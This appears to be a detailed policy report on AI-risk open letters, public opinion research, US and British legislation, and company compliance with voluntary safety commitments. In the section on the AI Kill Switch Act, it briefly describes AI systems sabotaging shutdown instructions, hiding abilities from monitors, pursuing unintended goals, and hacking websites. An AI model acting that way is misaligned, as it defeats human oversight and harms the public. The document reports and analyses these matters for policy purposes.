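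Jobs ranked first, children second, and existential risk last overall. Existential risk also ranked last or second to last in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and respond best to things that could happen to them. These explanations are plausible, but none of them was checked in the test.

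The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but it yields only a ranking. Someone who found all 18 messages moving could give the same answers as someone who found them all feeble. An organiser who learns that extinction came last doesn't know whether a letter about it would get fewer signatures or none. Three sentences are also weak evidence about a whole theme. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about a chatbot therapist that had made its user doubt what was real, while the other two messages on that theme scored about average.

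In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain. So although people found the theme of jobs most compelling, it may not get many of them to contact a legislator.

The researchers are campaigners who wanted to know how to mobilise the public. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, which runs public campaigns on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. Their finding does not obviously suit them, since many of their allies are drawn to the message that came last.

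This result is consistent with the Oxford dissertation, where fear raised support for a pause. The dissertation compared a full article with no article, whereas this study compared a line about extinction with a line about children. A warning can persuade people that a risk is serious but still be less likely to make them act than a story about a child.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

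A more serious objection than weak results is that the warnings do damage. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose paper "Stochastic Parrots" the Pause letter had cited, replied on 31 March 2023 in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals. They wrote, "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse."

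They said people should look instead at how companies were exploiting workers and taking data without permission, how synthetic media were reproducing prejudice and polluting public information, and how a few people were gaining power at everyone else's expense. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Their co-author Margaret Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

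The extinction statement got the same response. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, called it "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, and argued that such talk distracts the public and regulators. Alex Hanna and Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that companies' research reports misdirect regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. *Nature* made a similar argument in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* disputes.

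Part of the critics' causal claim can be tested. If they are right about the public, people who have just read about extinction from AI should care less about bias or lost jobs.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with an opening paragraph. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style constant. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

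The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Results for present harms were mixed.

| Rating of present harms after extinction headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
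| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after correcting for the number of things tested, and it is in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts. The −0.42 is the critics' best evidence. It narrowly missed the usual threshold, so it shouldn't be ignored, but the effect did not appear again in the third and largest experiment. People in every group thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or.'"

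This is good evidence against the simplest version of the criticism, in which a reader who worries about extinction stops worrying about discrimination. It is much weaker evidence about journalists and legislators. A participant can rate both kinds of risk nine out of ten, but an editor with room for one story about AI has to choose between them, as does a committee with time for one hearing. An experiment on readers could find no distraction even if newsrooms and parliaments were distracted. The participants also saw only five headlines, once, and years of such headlines might have a different effect.

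Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to identify the harms described in 42,853 English-language news articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Broad societal risks ranked first of six categories, followed by legal and rights-related risks, while existential risk ranked fifth, ahead of only environmental risk. The press as a whole therefore kept covering present harms during the period when the Pause letter and the extinction statement came out. However, the sample leaves out most articles behind paywalls, and the ranking can't show whether present harms would have received more coverage without the letters.

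Attention to extinction could also have drawn attention to AI's present harms. It may displace subjects unrelated to AI, then spread to AI's other problems. Reuters interviewed Mitchell about present harms that week because the Pause letter had cited her paper.

Gebru and colleagues also argue that describing AI as a powerful mind shifts responsibility from the company to the machine. The experiments did not test this claim. After reading about extinction, a reader might worry just as much about discrimination but blame the algorithm instead of the people who sold it. Hoes and Gilardi's ratings of harms would not measure that shift in blame.

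### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In the Pause letter, the Future of Life Institute relied on AI researchers and technology executives to present its case. The page for the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which the institute released in March 2026, instead begins with organisations' logos. The first six belong to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank; the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions; the Congress of Christian Leaders; the American Federation of Teachers; the G20 Interfaith Forum; and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA.

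The individual signers come from both the political left and right. Yoshua Bengio is still listed first, followed by Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. The broadcaster Glenn Beck, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, also signed. Religious support came mostly from leaders and associations, and hardly any individual churches signed.

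The subject changed too. The declaration's principles cover human control, the concentration of power, human experience, liberty and corporate accountability, with a lot about children and families. These resemble the concerns that did well in the message test. The Seismic Foundation signed the declaration, though that doesn't show that its research influenced the text. The declaration also addresses several of the present harms that critics said the Pause letter ignored.

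A list like this could persuade people whom computer scientists don't reach. A listener who trusts Beck and has never heard of Bengio may take Beck's warning seriously, and a teacher may take the union's seriously. The signatories near the top of the list are varied, but the entries further down are less carefully selected. The organisations include one called "Self", and several appear twice. Project Liberty Institute signed but said that some provisions on liability and competition still needed work.

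### The sponsor's poll and its paired statements

The Future of Life Institute published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters alongside the declaration. The poll was conducted online on 19 and 20 February and had a margin of error of 4.7 percentage points (*New Poll*, 2026). On the main question, 80% chose an approach that keeps humans in charge of AI, and 10% chose fast development with few rules. The institute called this "a clear public mandate". Keeping humans in charge was chosen by 89% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 73% of Trump voters.

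Voters had to choose between two sets of positions. In Statement A, AI serves people rather than replacing them, humans stay in charge, society prevents concentrations of power, children and relationships are protected, privacy rights are strong, and companies answer for harm. In Statement B, AI moves fast, the country avoids heavy rules, safety comes mainly from engineering and testing, and markets decide what works.

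Nearly everyone wants at least one of the things in Statement A, while Statement B lists means but not their benefits. It leaves out new medicines, cheaper goods and staying ahead of China, the reasons people usually give for moving fast.

Suppose that of 100 voters, 40 want strict rules for AI, 40 want children protected but otherwise few rules, and 20 want speed above all. The second group doesn't fully agree with either statement, but most of them would choose statement A because it protects children. A then wins by up to 80 to 20, although 60 of the 100 voters oppose strict rules in general. An industry group could do the reverse by offering one statement in which AI cures diseases, creates jobs and keeps America ahead while companies pay for any harm they cause, and another in which officials decide which AI products people may use. That poll would probably also find a large majority,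 including some of the same people.

People tend to agree with whatever a pollster reads out, and paired statements avoid this problem by asking them to choose between two positions. A fair pair would give each side's best reasons, preferably in words that side's supporters had approved.

The institute also asked narrower questions. Asked whether AI must stay under human control or have more independence for the sake of speed and scale, 77% of respondents chose control and 11% chose independence. On a plain agree-or-disagree question, worded much like the institute's own 2025 statement, 69% agreed with a conditional prohibition on superintelligence and 9% disagreed. These results are harder to explain by bundling, and even with a generous allowance for wording, it seems safe to say that more Americans favour restrictions on advanced AI than oppose them.

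The voters answered in February, before the declaration came out, so their answers can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. The institute could find out fairly cheaply by repeating YouGov's experiment with a larger sample, telling half the respondents that Bannon and Rice had both signed and leaving the names out for the rest.

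## From open letter to government policy

Nobody in government has to answer an open letter or act on a poll. A letter about AI changes policy only if an official or legislator decides to do something. Organisers can encourage that by bringing a subject to politicians' attention, making it safer for them to say what they already think, supplying wording for a resolution or bill, or bringing together people who go on lobbying after the news coverage ends.

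### Four routes to a lawmaker

Drawing attention to a subject helps most when politicians don't yet know about it. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI, says on its home page, *Superintelligent AI*, that most lawmakers have never heard of the technology or its risks.

Public warnings sometimes get a quick response. In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke out about existential risks from their companies' products. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that within about a week, members of both parties had started new efforts to regulate AI and revived older bills. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their bill to assess and monitor AI systems. But in their letter to congressional leaders, the reason they gave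 was that AI agents had hacked public websites. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess.

Politicians who are already worried about AI may need political cover more than information. An MP who is alone in calling for a ban on superintelligence can look eccentric. It is easier to join the more than 125 British lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign, including Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Those lawmakers also have cover from experts, because ControlAI's page opens with the claim that "top experts" put the extinction risk from AI on a par with nuclear war.

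Borrowed wording is the easiest influence to document, because anyone can compare the texts. California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar Principles by name. In September 2026, five state legislators called for "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier of AI development", borrowing a phrase from *Pacing the Frontier*, an employee letter published about five weeks earlier. That letter had asked the government for help, while the legislators directed their request to the companies.

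Organisers can also stay involved in politics after a letter is published. The Future of Life Institute reports in *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* that it collected almost 65,000 signatures for the Superintelligence Statement in the first days. The former Irish president Mary Robinson, who signed the statement, and the institute's executive director also endorse ControlAI's campaign. The following July, ControlAI and an official from the institute endorsed a bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. Many of the same people and organisations appear at each stage, although the letter did not create this coalition.

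### Why influence is hard to prove

The shutdown bill shows how easily people can misread a law's origins. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents it as a response to the Hugging Face break-in and to an incident in which the Commerce Department needed an export law to shut down two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

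The copy of the bill on Lieu's website has a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Unless Lieu had private warning, the breach can't be why the sponsors wrote the bill, though it may explain why they introduced it two days after the disclosure. The Commerce Department had acted in June, early enough to have been a reason for writing it. *Pacing the Frontier* came out on 28 July, after the bill was introduced, so it played no part.

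Without the stamp, a reader would probably have accepted the press release's account. Politicians have good reasons to link a bill to the week's news, and anyone who wants to credit a letter faces the same temptation.

ChatGPT was the competing explanation for politicians' interest in AI in 2023, as it was for changes in public opinion. A politician who became interested that spring could have been responding to the Pause letter, ChatGPT, or news coverage that mentioned both.

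Companies were also lobbying. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reports that in what appears to be the third quarter of 2025, Anthropic spent $1.01 million, OpenAI $920,000, the chipmaker Nvidia $1.9 million and Meta $5.8 million. Nvidia had spent $80,000 in the same quarter a year earlier. Meta's total is harder to compare because it lobbies on much besides AI. Private lobbying meetings seldom leave a text that outsiders can compare with a bill, so open letters may get credit for changes that lobbyists brought about.

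### What the letters asked for and what happened

In the table, a link is "shown" if the people behind an outcome cited the text or reused its wording, and "only plausible" if the only evidence is similar timing and subject.

| Text and request | Outcome by December 2026 | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter: labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | No six-month pause took place | None |
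| Pause letter: governments impose a moratorium if labs refuse | No government did | None |
| Pause letter: labs and independent experts write shared safety protocols | Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, but each writes its own | Only plausible |
| Pause letter: new AI regulators | Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to monitor risks, and members of the US Congress have proposed a regulator | Only plausible |
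| Extinction statement: make the risk of extinction a global priority | Britain held an international summit on AI safety in 2023, and the US and China signed its declaration | Only plausible |
| Superintelligence Statement: prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | No country has prohibited it, but researchers have drafted an international agreement | Shown for the draft |

Governments adopted the easier requests, such as holding a summit, but not harder ones, such as halting the most valuable work of several large companies. This pattern is weak evidence of the letters' influence, because governments would probably have chosen the easier measures anyway.

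### Hearings, Bletchley and the British campaign

The link between the open letters and hearings in the US Congress is plausible but not established. Sam Altman testified to a Senate committee in May 2023, about eight weeks after the Pause letter and two weeks before the extinction statement, so the extinction statement can't have prompted that hearing. The Pause letter might have, but senators had an obvious reason to question the head of OpenAI, which had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier.

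The idea for the Bletchley summit of November 2023 predates both texts. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces it to a House of Lords committee, which in April 2018 proposed a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The proposal differed from the summit Britain eventually held, because the committee wanted to discuss the ethical use of AI and thought the technology's real risks were "far more mundane" than superintelligence.

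British policy changed a great deal in the sixteen months before the summit. In July 2022 the government was still asking regulators to focus on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks". It then hosted a meeting on the safety of the most advanced AI, which 27 countries attended. Ritchie and colleagues credit ChatGPT with galvanising concern that the earlier approach was insufficient. The Pause letter and the extinction statement appeared during those months and dealt with the summit's subject, so they may well have influenced the government, but ChatGPT alone could have led it to the same decision.

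Some people thought the summit gave too much attention to the letters' concerns. The British Academy's *Possibilities of AI for the public good* (2023) describes an October 2023 roundtable with the government's technology department, where participants advised that emphasising "speculative, long-term risks" could undermine public confidence that anyone was dealing with present ones. This confirms that officials had chosen the letters' subject, but not that the letters persuaded them.

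ControlAI's later campaign is better documented. By its own count, the group has briefed more than 400 lawmakers in Britain, the United States, Canada and Germany since November 2024, as well as the British prime minister's office. It has more than 30 supporters in Canada in addition to those in Britain, and it attributes the British support partly to thousands of messages from constituents.

The supporters' names are public, so their support can be verified. ControlAI itself estimated the effect of the messages, and nobody has measured how many lawmakers would have signed after a briefing alone. The House of Commons has 650 members and the House of Lords several hundred more, so the campaign is still far from a majority. The government elected in 2024 had promised to regulate frontier AI development but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote in 2025.

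### What a prohibition on superintelligence would involve

Dean Ball's main complaint about the Superintelligence Statement was that it didn't explain how a ban would work. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Scher and Abecassis, have since proposed a plan in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They quote the statement and say they are describing what its prohibition could look like in practice.

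The proposal would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations it uses. Runs of more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The United States and China would lead the coalition and check each other's compliance, because neither would trust the other's word.

Inspectors can't see a calculation from outside, so the plan relies on controlling chips. The coalition would locate existing AI chips through supply records, power consumption, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

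If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, sixteen chips would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. That is too slow to be much use in a race, so the limit might work. However, they would reach 10²² in about a week, so an unmonitored group could secretly do some of the smaller runs that are supposed to need approval.

Better algorithms would gradually let developers get more capability from each operation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or makes cheating harder to detect. This restriction would probably be harder to enforce than the limit on chips, because researchers can come up with new ideas without buying hardware.

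The plan partly confirms Ball's fear that a ban would cover much more than superintelligence. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which nobody considers superintelligent, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. The researchers chose a low limit because no one knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also want to stop development before AI can automate AI research, while the statement mentions only superintelligence.

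They acknowledge that the halt could last decades, that people would lose benefits better AI might have brought, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections could leak secrets. They also see some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than on the current path. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% could reasonably reject the plan.

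Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. But legislators who like the statement now have a draft to debate, and Ball's objection that supporters have no workable proposal is somewhat weaker.

### Letters that answer letters

Well-known open letters often prompt opposing ones. On 7 June 2023, BCS, Britain's professional body for information technology, began inviting signatures for a letter meant to counter "AI doom". BCS's *The future of AI* reports that 1,374 people had signed by 14 July. The first of the letter's three sentences denies that AI is an existential threat and calls it a "transformative force for good" if people make the right decisions about it. The other two ask for professional standards, a code of conduct, international collaboration and "fully resourced regulation".

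PC Gamer's *AI will be a 'transformative force for good' says expert-signed open letter* called the text "almost ridiculously short" and complained that it offered nothing concrete in support. The criticism is fair, but the extinction statement was even shorter and offered no evidence either. BBC's *More than 1,300 experts call AI a force for good* described all the signers as experts, although the published names include a journalist who ran a think tank. BCS has around 70,000 members, so even if every signer were a member, they would make up only 2% of the total.

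BCS raised a more substantial objection to the Pause letter, arguing that some countries and organisations would ignore a pause and that bad actors would gain an advantage. Its chief executive wanted "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, which would also increase demand for the services of professional bodies like BCS.

The disagreement was narrower than the press coverage suggested, since both letters called for regulation but differed on what governments should regulate. BCS wanted rules on how people use AI rather than on the technology itself, and this was already British policy. Supporters of either letter could have claimed a success over the next few months, because the government held a summit on the dangers that BCS had played down but kept to BCS's preferred approach and did not regulate frontier development.

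The exchange of July 2026 had wealthier backers. Nvidia and Amazon signed the companies' letter of 24 July, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", and OpenAI joined later. The letter argues that relying only on closed models is not safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, while many researchers can examine an open model and find its faults. It also argues that relying on a few closed models would leave control of critical technology too concentrated. Willison was surprised that the letter also defends distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

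Anthropic did not sign. It published its own position three days later. Dario Amodei warned that authoritarian governments could build models more powerful than American ones, and that people could misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Anthropic called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations" but said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

Each side's argument suits its business. Nvidia can sell chips to everyone who runs an open model, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that competitors might copy through distillation. Both arguments also have merit. Outsiders find faults in models they can inspect, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault after release can't take back the copies people have downloaded. The Lieu–Moran bill would do little about those copies, because it applies to companies that provide AI through a hosted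 or similar service.

### The charge of self-interest

Critics suspect that AI companies back safety letters to shape the rules in their own favour. One version of the charge is that the companies want strict rules because smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. If so, the companies should support strict bills. Another is that they praise regulation only to look responsible, in which case they should oppose the bills.

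The research group AI Now Institute (2025) asks who benefits from the attention to AGI. It calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because, in its view, a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over every other concern. A letter about AGI could therefore help companies even if it led to no regulation, by making their products seem more important than the objections to them. The institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* adds that companies spent 2023 insisting they were "pro-regulation", and calls such promises "fickle".

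Spending on the 2026 elections lends this some support. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anna Brockman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Leading the Future. This network of political groups argues that regulation helps China and entrenches established companies, and it wants a single federal law to override state rules. About a month after the elections, Greg Brockman and Altman called for standards to keep people "in control of the future".

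Brockman could sincerely want one national standard instead of fifty state ones. Still, someone who heard OpenAI's warnings in 2023 would not have expected its president to fund that network. The donation is also hard to reconcile with critics' claim that OpenAI wants heavy regulation to keep competitors out, because he was funding opposition to rules that would supposedly have protected the company.

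In a September post that called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax, President Trump asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Cynics would answer that the leaders don't expect to get regulation that strong, but the leaders may also mean what they say.

The best reply to the charge is that legislators can write rules that don't burden newcomers. The Lieu–Moran bill exempts companies that earned less than $500 million from the technology in the previous year, so it mainly affects the largest firms. Many signers of the safety letters are academics with no obvious stake in such firms. A company's motive also doesn't determine whether its warning is true. A rule that protects the public may be worth having even if it also helps Anthropic, and legislators can judge its merits from the text of the bill.

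### The state legislators' request

In a statement published by the New York State Assembly in September 2026, five state legislators from New York, Illinois and California asked all frontier AI companies to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. They asked for this instead of another law. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and outsiders would be able to verify it.

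The legislators, who had sponsored what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI, expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. They wrote that the framework would not replace action by states, Congress or international bodies, and that companies had the expertise and moral responsibility to begin.

The legislators' request has a gap similar to the one in the Superintelligence Statement. They ask companies to cooperate until progress on safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race, but they don't say how to measure either. Federal antitrust law also made it risky for the companies to agree on a pace, and state legislators can't waive it. Nine days later, Amodei proposed similar agreed limits. It is plausible that the legislators influenced him, but he credited other events.

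### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Lieu and Moran, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. Companies that offer such a system to others and meet a revenue threshold would have to keep the ability to stop it running, cut off users and shut it down. They would have 15 days to report a covered incident.

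Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator did not intend. They would also include unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage. After such an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime.

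A company that defies an order could face a fine of $20 million a day, which would be ruinous for one near the revenue threshold, earning about $1.4 million a day from the technology. But the fine comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a company earning more than that from one system would lose more by obeying than by paying. The government could also go to court, which might matter more to the largest companies.

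The bill would not meet the Pause letter's request, because it gives nobody the power to stop a company from training a new model. It also may not cover the breach its sponsors cited. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began during a test with an unreleased model, and that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and concerns systems that companies offer to others. A lawyer might reply that the test ended when the models reached the internet, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment.

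In late November the bill was still in committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January, when he would become the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House.

### Stronger bills

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models, make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and override state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

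Three more ambitious proposals had appeared by 4 December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main power | Limits on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody | Shutdown order after an incident | None |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | Blocking dangerous models | None |
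| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Approval required before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Blocking dangerous models | The regulator could limit growth in capabilities |

The original FRONTIER Act had backing from both parties and would have barred states from adding new obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, reversed that position in a new version that would set federal rules as a minimum and let states go further. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had introduced the original with her, had not formally signed on to the new version.

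The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the letters asked for. It would let the regulator require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep meaningful human oversight, which could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues call it the first bill to directly address the pace of AI development. This focus closely matches the July statement's request, but the bill's sponsors could have got the idea from Amodei's essay or the September paper on an intelligence explosion. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

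### After the midterm elections

The Democrats' victory in November improved the prospects of such bills. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, even though AI had not decided most people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributed the victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology.

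An exit poll cited by Gage found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. This doesn't contradict Hashim, because someone can care a lot about data centres and still vote for the party they always support. Voters also sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. Those votes are better evidence of opposition to particular data centres than of support for a ban on superintelligence, which was not on the ballot.

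AI-focused super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, spent $72.3 million on the campaign. Despite the industry's wealth, its side spent $27.9 million of this, while groups that favoured safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds spent $44.4 million. All 11 candidates whom the populist groups targeted lost, though some might have lost anyway in such a lopsided election.

Trump can still veto any bill, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. The morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if every member voted. In early December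 the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy.

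## Whether companies keep their public promises

Most of the AI companies' safety promises are voluntary. One study found public documents showing that companies had done about half of what they promised the White House in 2023. Researchers have also found that 12 of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments have published the safety framework they promised.

### The White House commitments

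Fifteen companies made the eight commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies say they intend to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that made the commitments on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments' wording, using documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of 30 (83%), and Apple did worst with four (13%).

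| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that users can recognise them | 92% |
| Report publicly what their models can and can't do | 64% |
| Research risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about dangers with each other and with governments | 53% |
| Have insiders and outsiders try to make models misbehave (red-teaming) | 35% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
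| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 17% or 23% |

A thief who copied a model's weights (its trained parameters) could run it without the company's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give two average scores for the commitment to protect weights, and it ranks last with either one. The 17% average in their abstract is based on 11 companies scoring zero, including the data company Palantir. In their full table of scores, Palantir has full marks, which raises the average to 23%.

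The top score of 92% is slightly inflated because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, which is still the highest score for any commitment.

### From a vague promise to yes-or-no questions

The seventh commitment shows how much the researchers had to decide for themselves. Its heading is about research on risks to society, including bias, discrimination and privacy. Under it, companies "commit generally" to stronger trust and safety teams, more AI safety research, better privacy and the protection of children. Wang and colleagues turned each of these four aims into a question.

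Wang and colleagues then set a test for each question. They gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the same goal. To pass on empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that it had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. The test for protecting children was easier. Meta passed because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

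None of the four questions is about discrimination, despite the heading. Google passed all four, so it scored 100% on this commitment. Adding a fifth question that Google failed would have lowered its score to 80% without any change in its conduct.

Two of the researchers scored every company independently. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but two people who answered yes or no at random would agree about half the time. A gap of a few points between two companies therefore means little. The gap between OpenAI and Apple is much too large to be explained by scoring disagreements.

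### What a zero means

A company scored zero on an indicator whenever the researchers found no adequate public evidence that it had done what it promised. But apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had promised very little about publishing evidence. A company that protected its model weights well without saying so publicly would score the same as one that left them unprotected.

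Secrecy is a reasonable defence for some of the zeros on security, since a detailed description of a company's safeguards could help an attacker. It is only a partial defence, because for each of the three indicators on weights, at least one company published enough to pass. It is a poor defence for the zeros on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a reward attracts reports only if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on that indicator, and most of them probably did not offer a reward.

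Other scores of zero may concern things a company never promised. The July 2023 promises about particular models covered only models more powerful overall than the best of that time, such as GPT-4. An early signatory that never developed a model more powerful than GPT-4 had promised very little about its own models, but Wang and colleagues still scored each company on its flagship model. They also point out that it makes little sense to ask companies that mostly don't develop models to protect model weights better.

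The scores could also be too high, since a company can publish an excellent policy and ignore it.

### What the companies would have done anyway

A company could get a perfect score even if its promise had changed nothing. If a company met 20 of the 30 indicators before it signed and 21 afterwards, it would score 70%, although the promise could have added at most one indicator.

Some of the conduct that earned points did not depend on the promise. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which they would have wanted to tell customers anyway. The automated part of the search also covered what each company had done since the start of 2023, about six months before any company signed.

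The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish evidence, but both had more than 15 months. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories already worked in ways that suited the commitments. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and none for similar companies that never signed, so it cannot separate the effect of signing from such differences.

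### What the companies say they achieved

Wang and colleagues report that half of the 16 signatories have published something about how they kept the commitments, but they disagreed with some of the claims. Meta, for example, said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material on its models' abilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited that as public reporting, but counted information sharing only if a company told other companies or governments something it had not made public. Under Meta's reading, the promise to share information would add nothing to the separate promise to report publicly, though the reading isn't absurd, since officials can read public documents too.

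Salesforce cited its programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covers its AI systems. Anthropic's account is the easiest to check because it pairs every commitment the company has made with what the company did about it. Wang and colleagues recommend this format to other companies, but note that the list does not show that Anthropic's actions were sufficient.

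*MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories to describe their own progress a year after they signed, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues summarise the answers as showing progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on sharing information or letting outsiders report flaws. The claim about red-teaming is fairly well supported. The six companies that replied average 67% on that commitment, compared with 35% across all 16 companies.

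### The Seoul commitments

Each company that signed at Seoul in May 2024 made at least one promise that anybody can check, which was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

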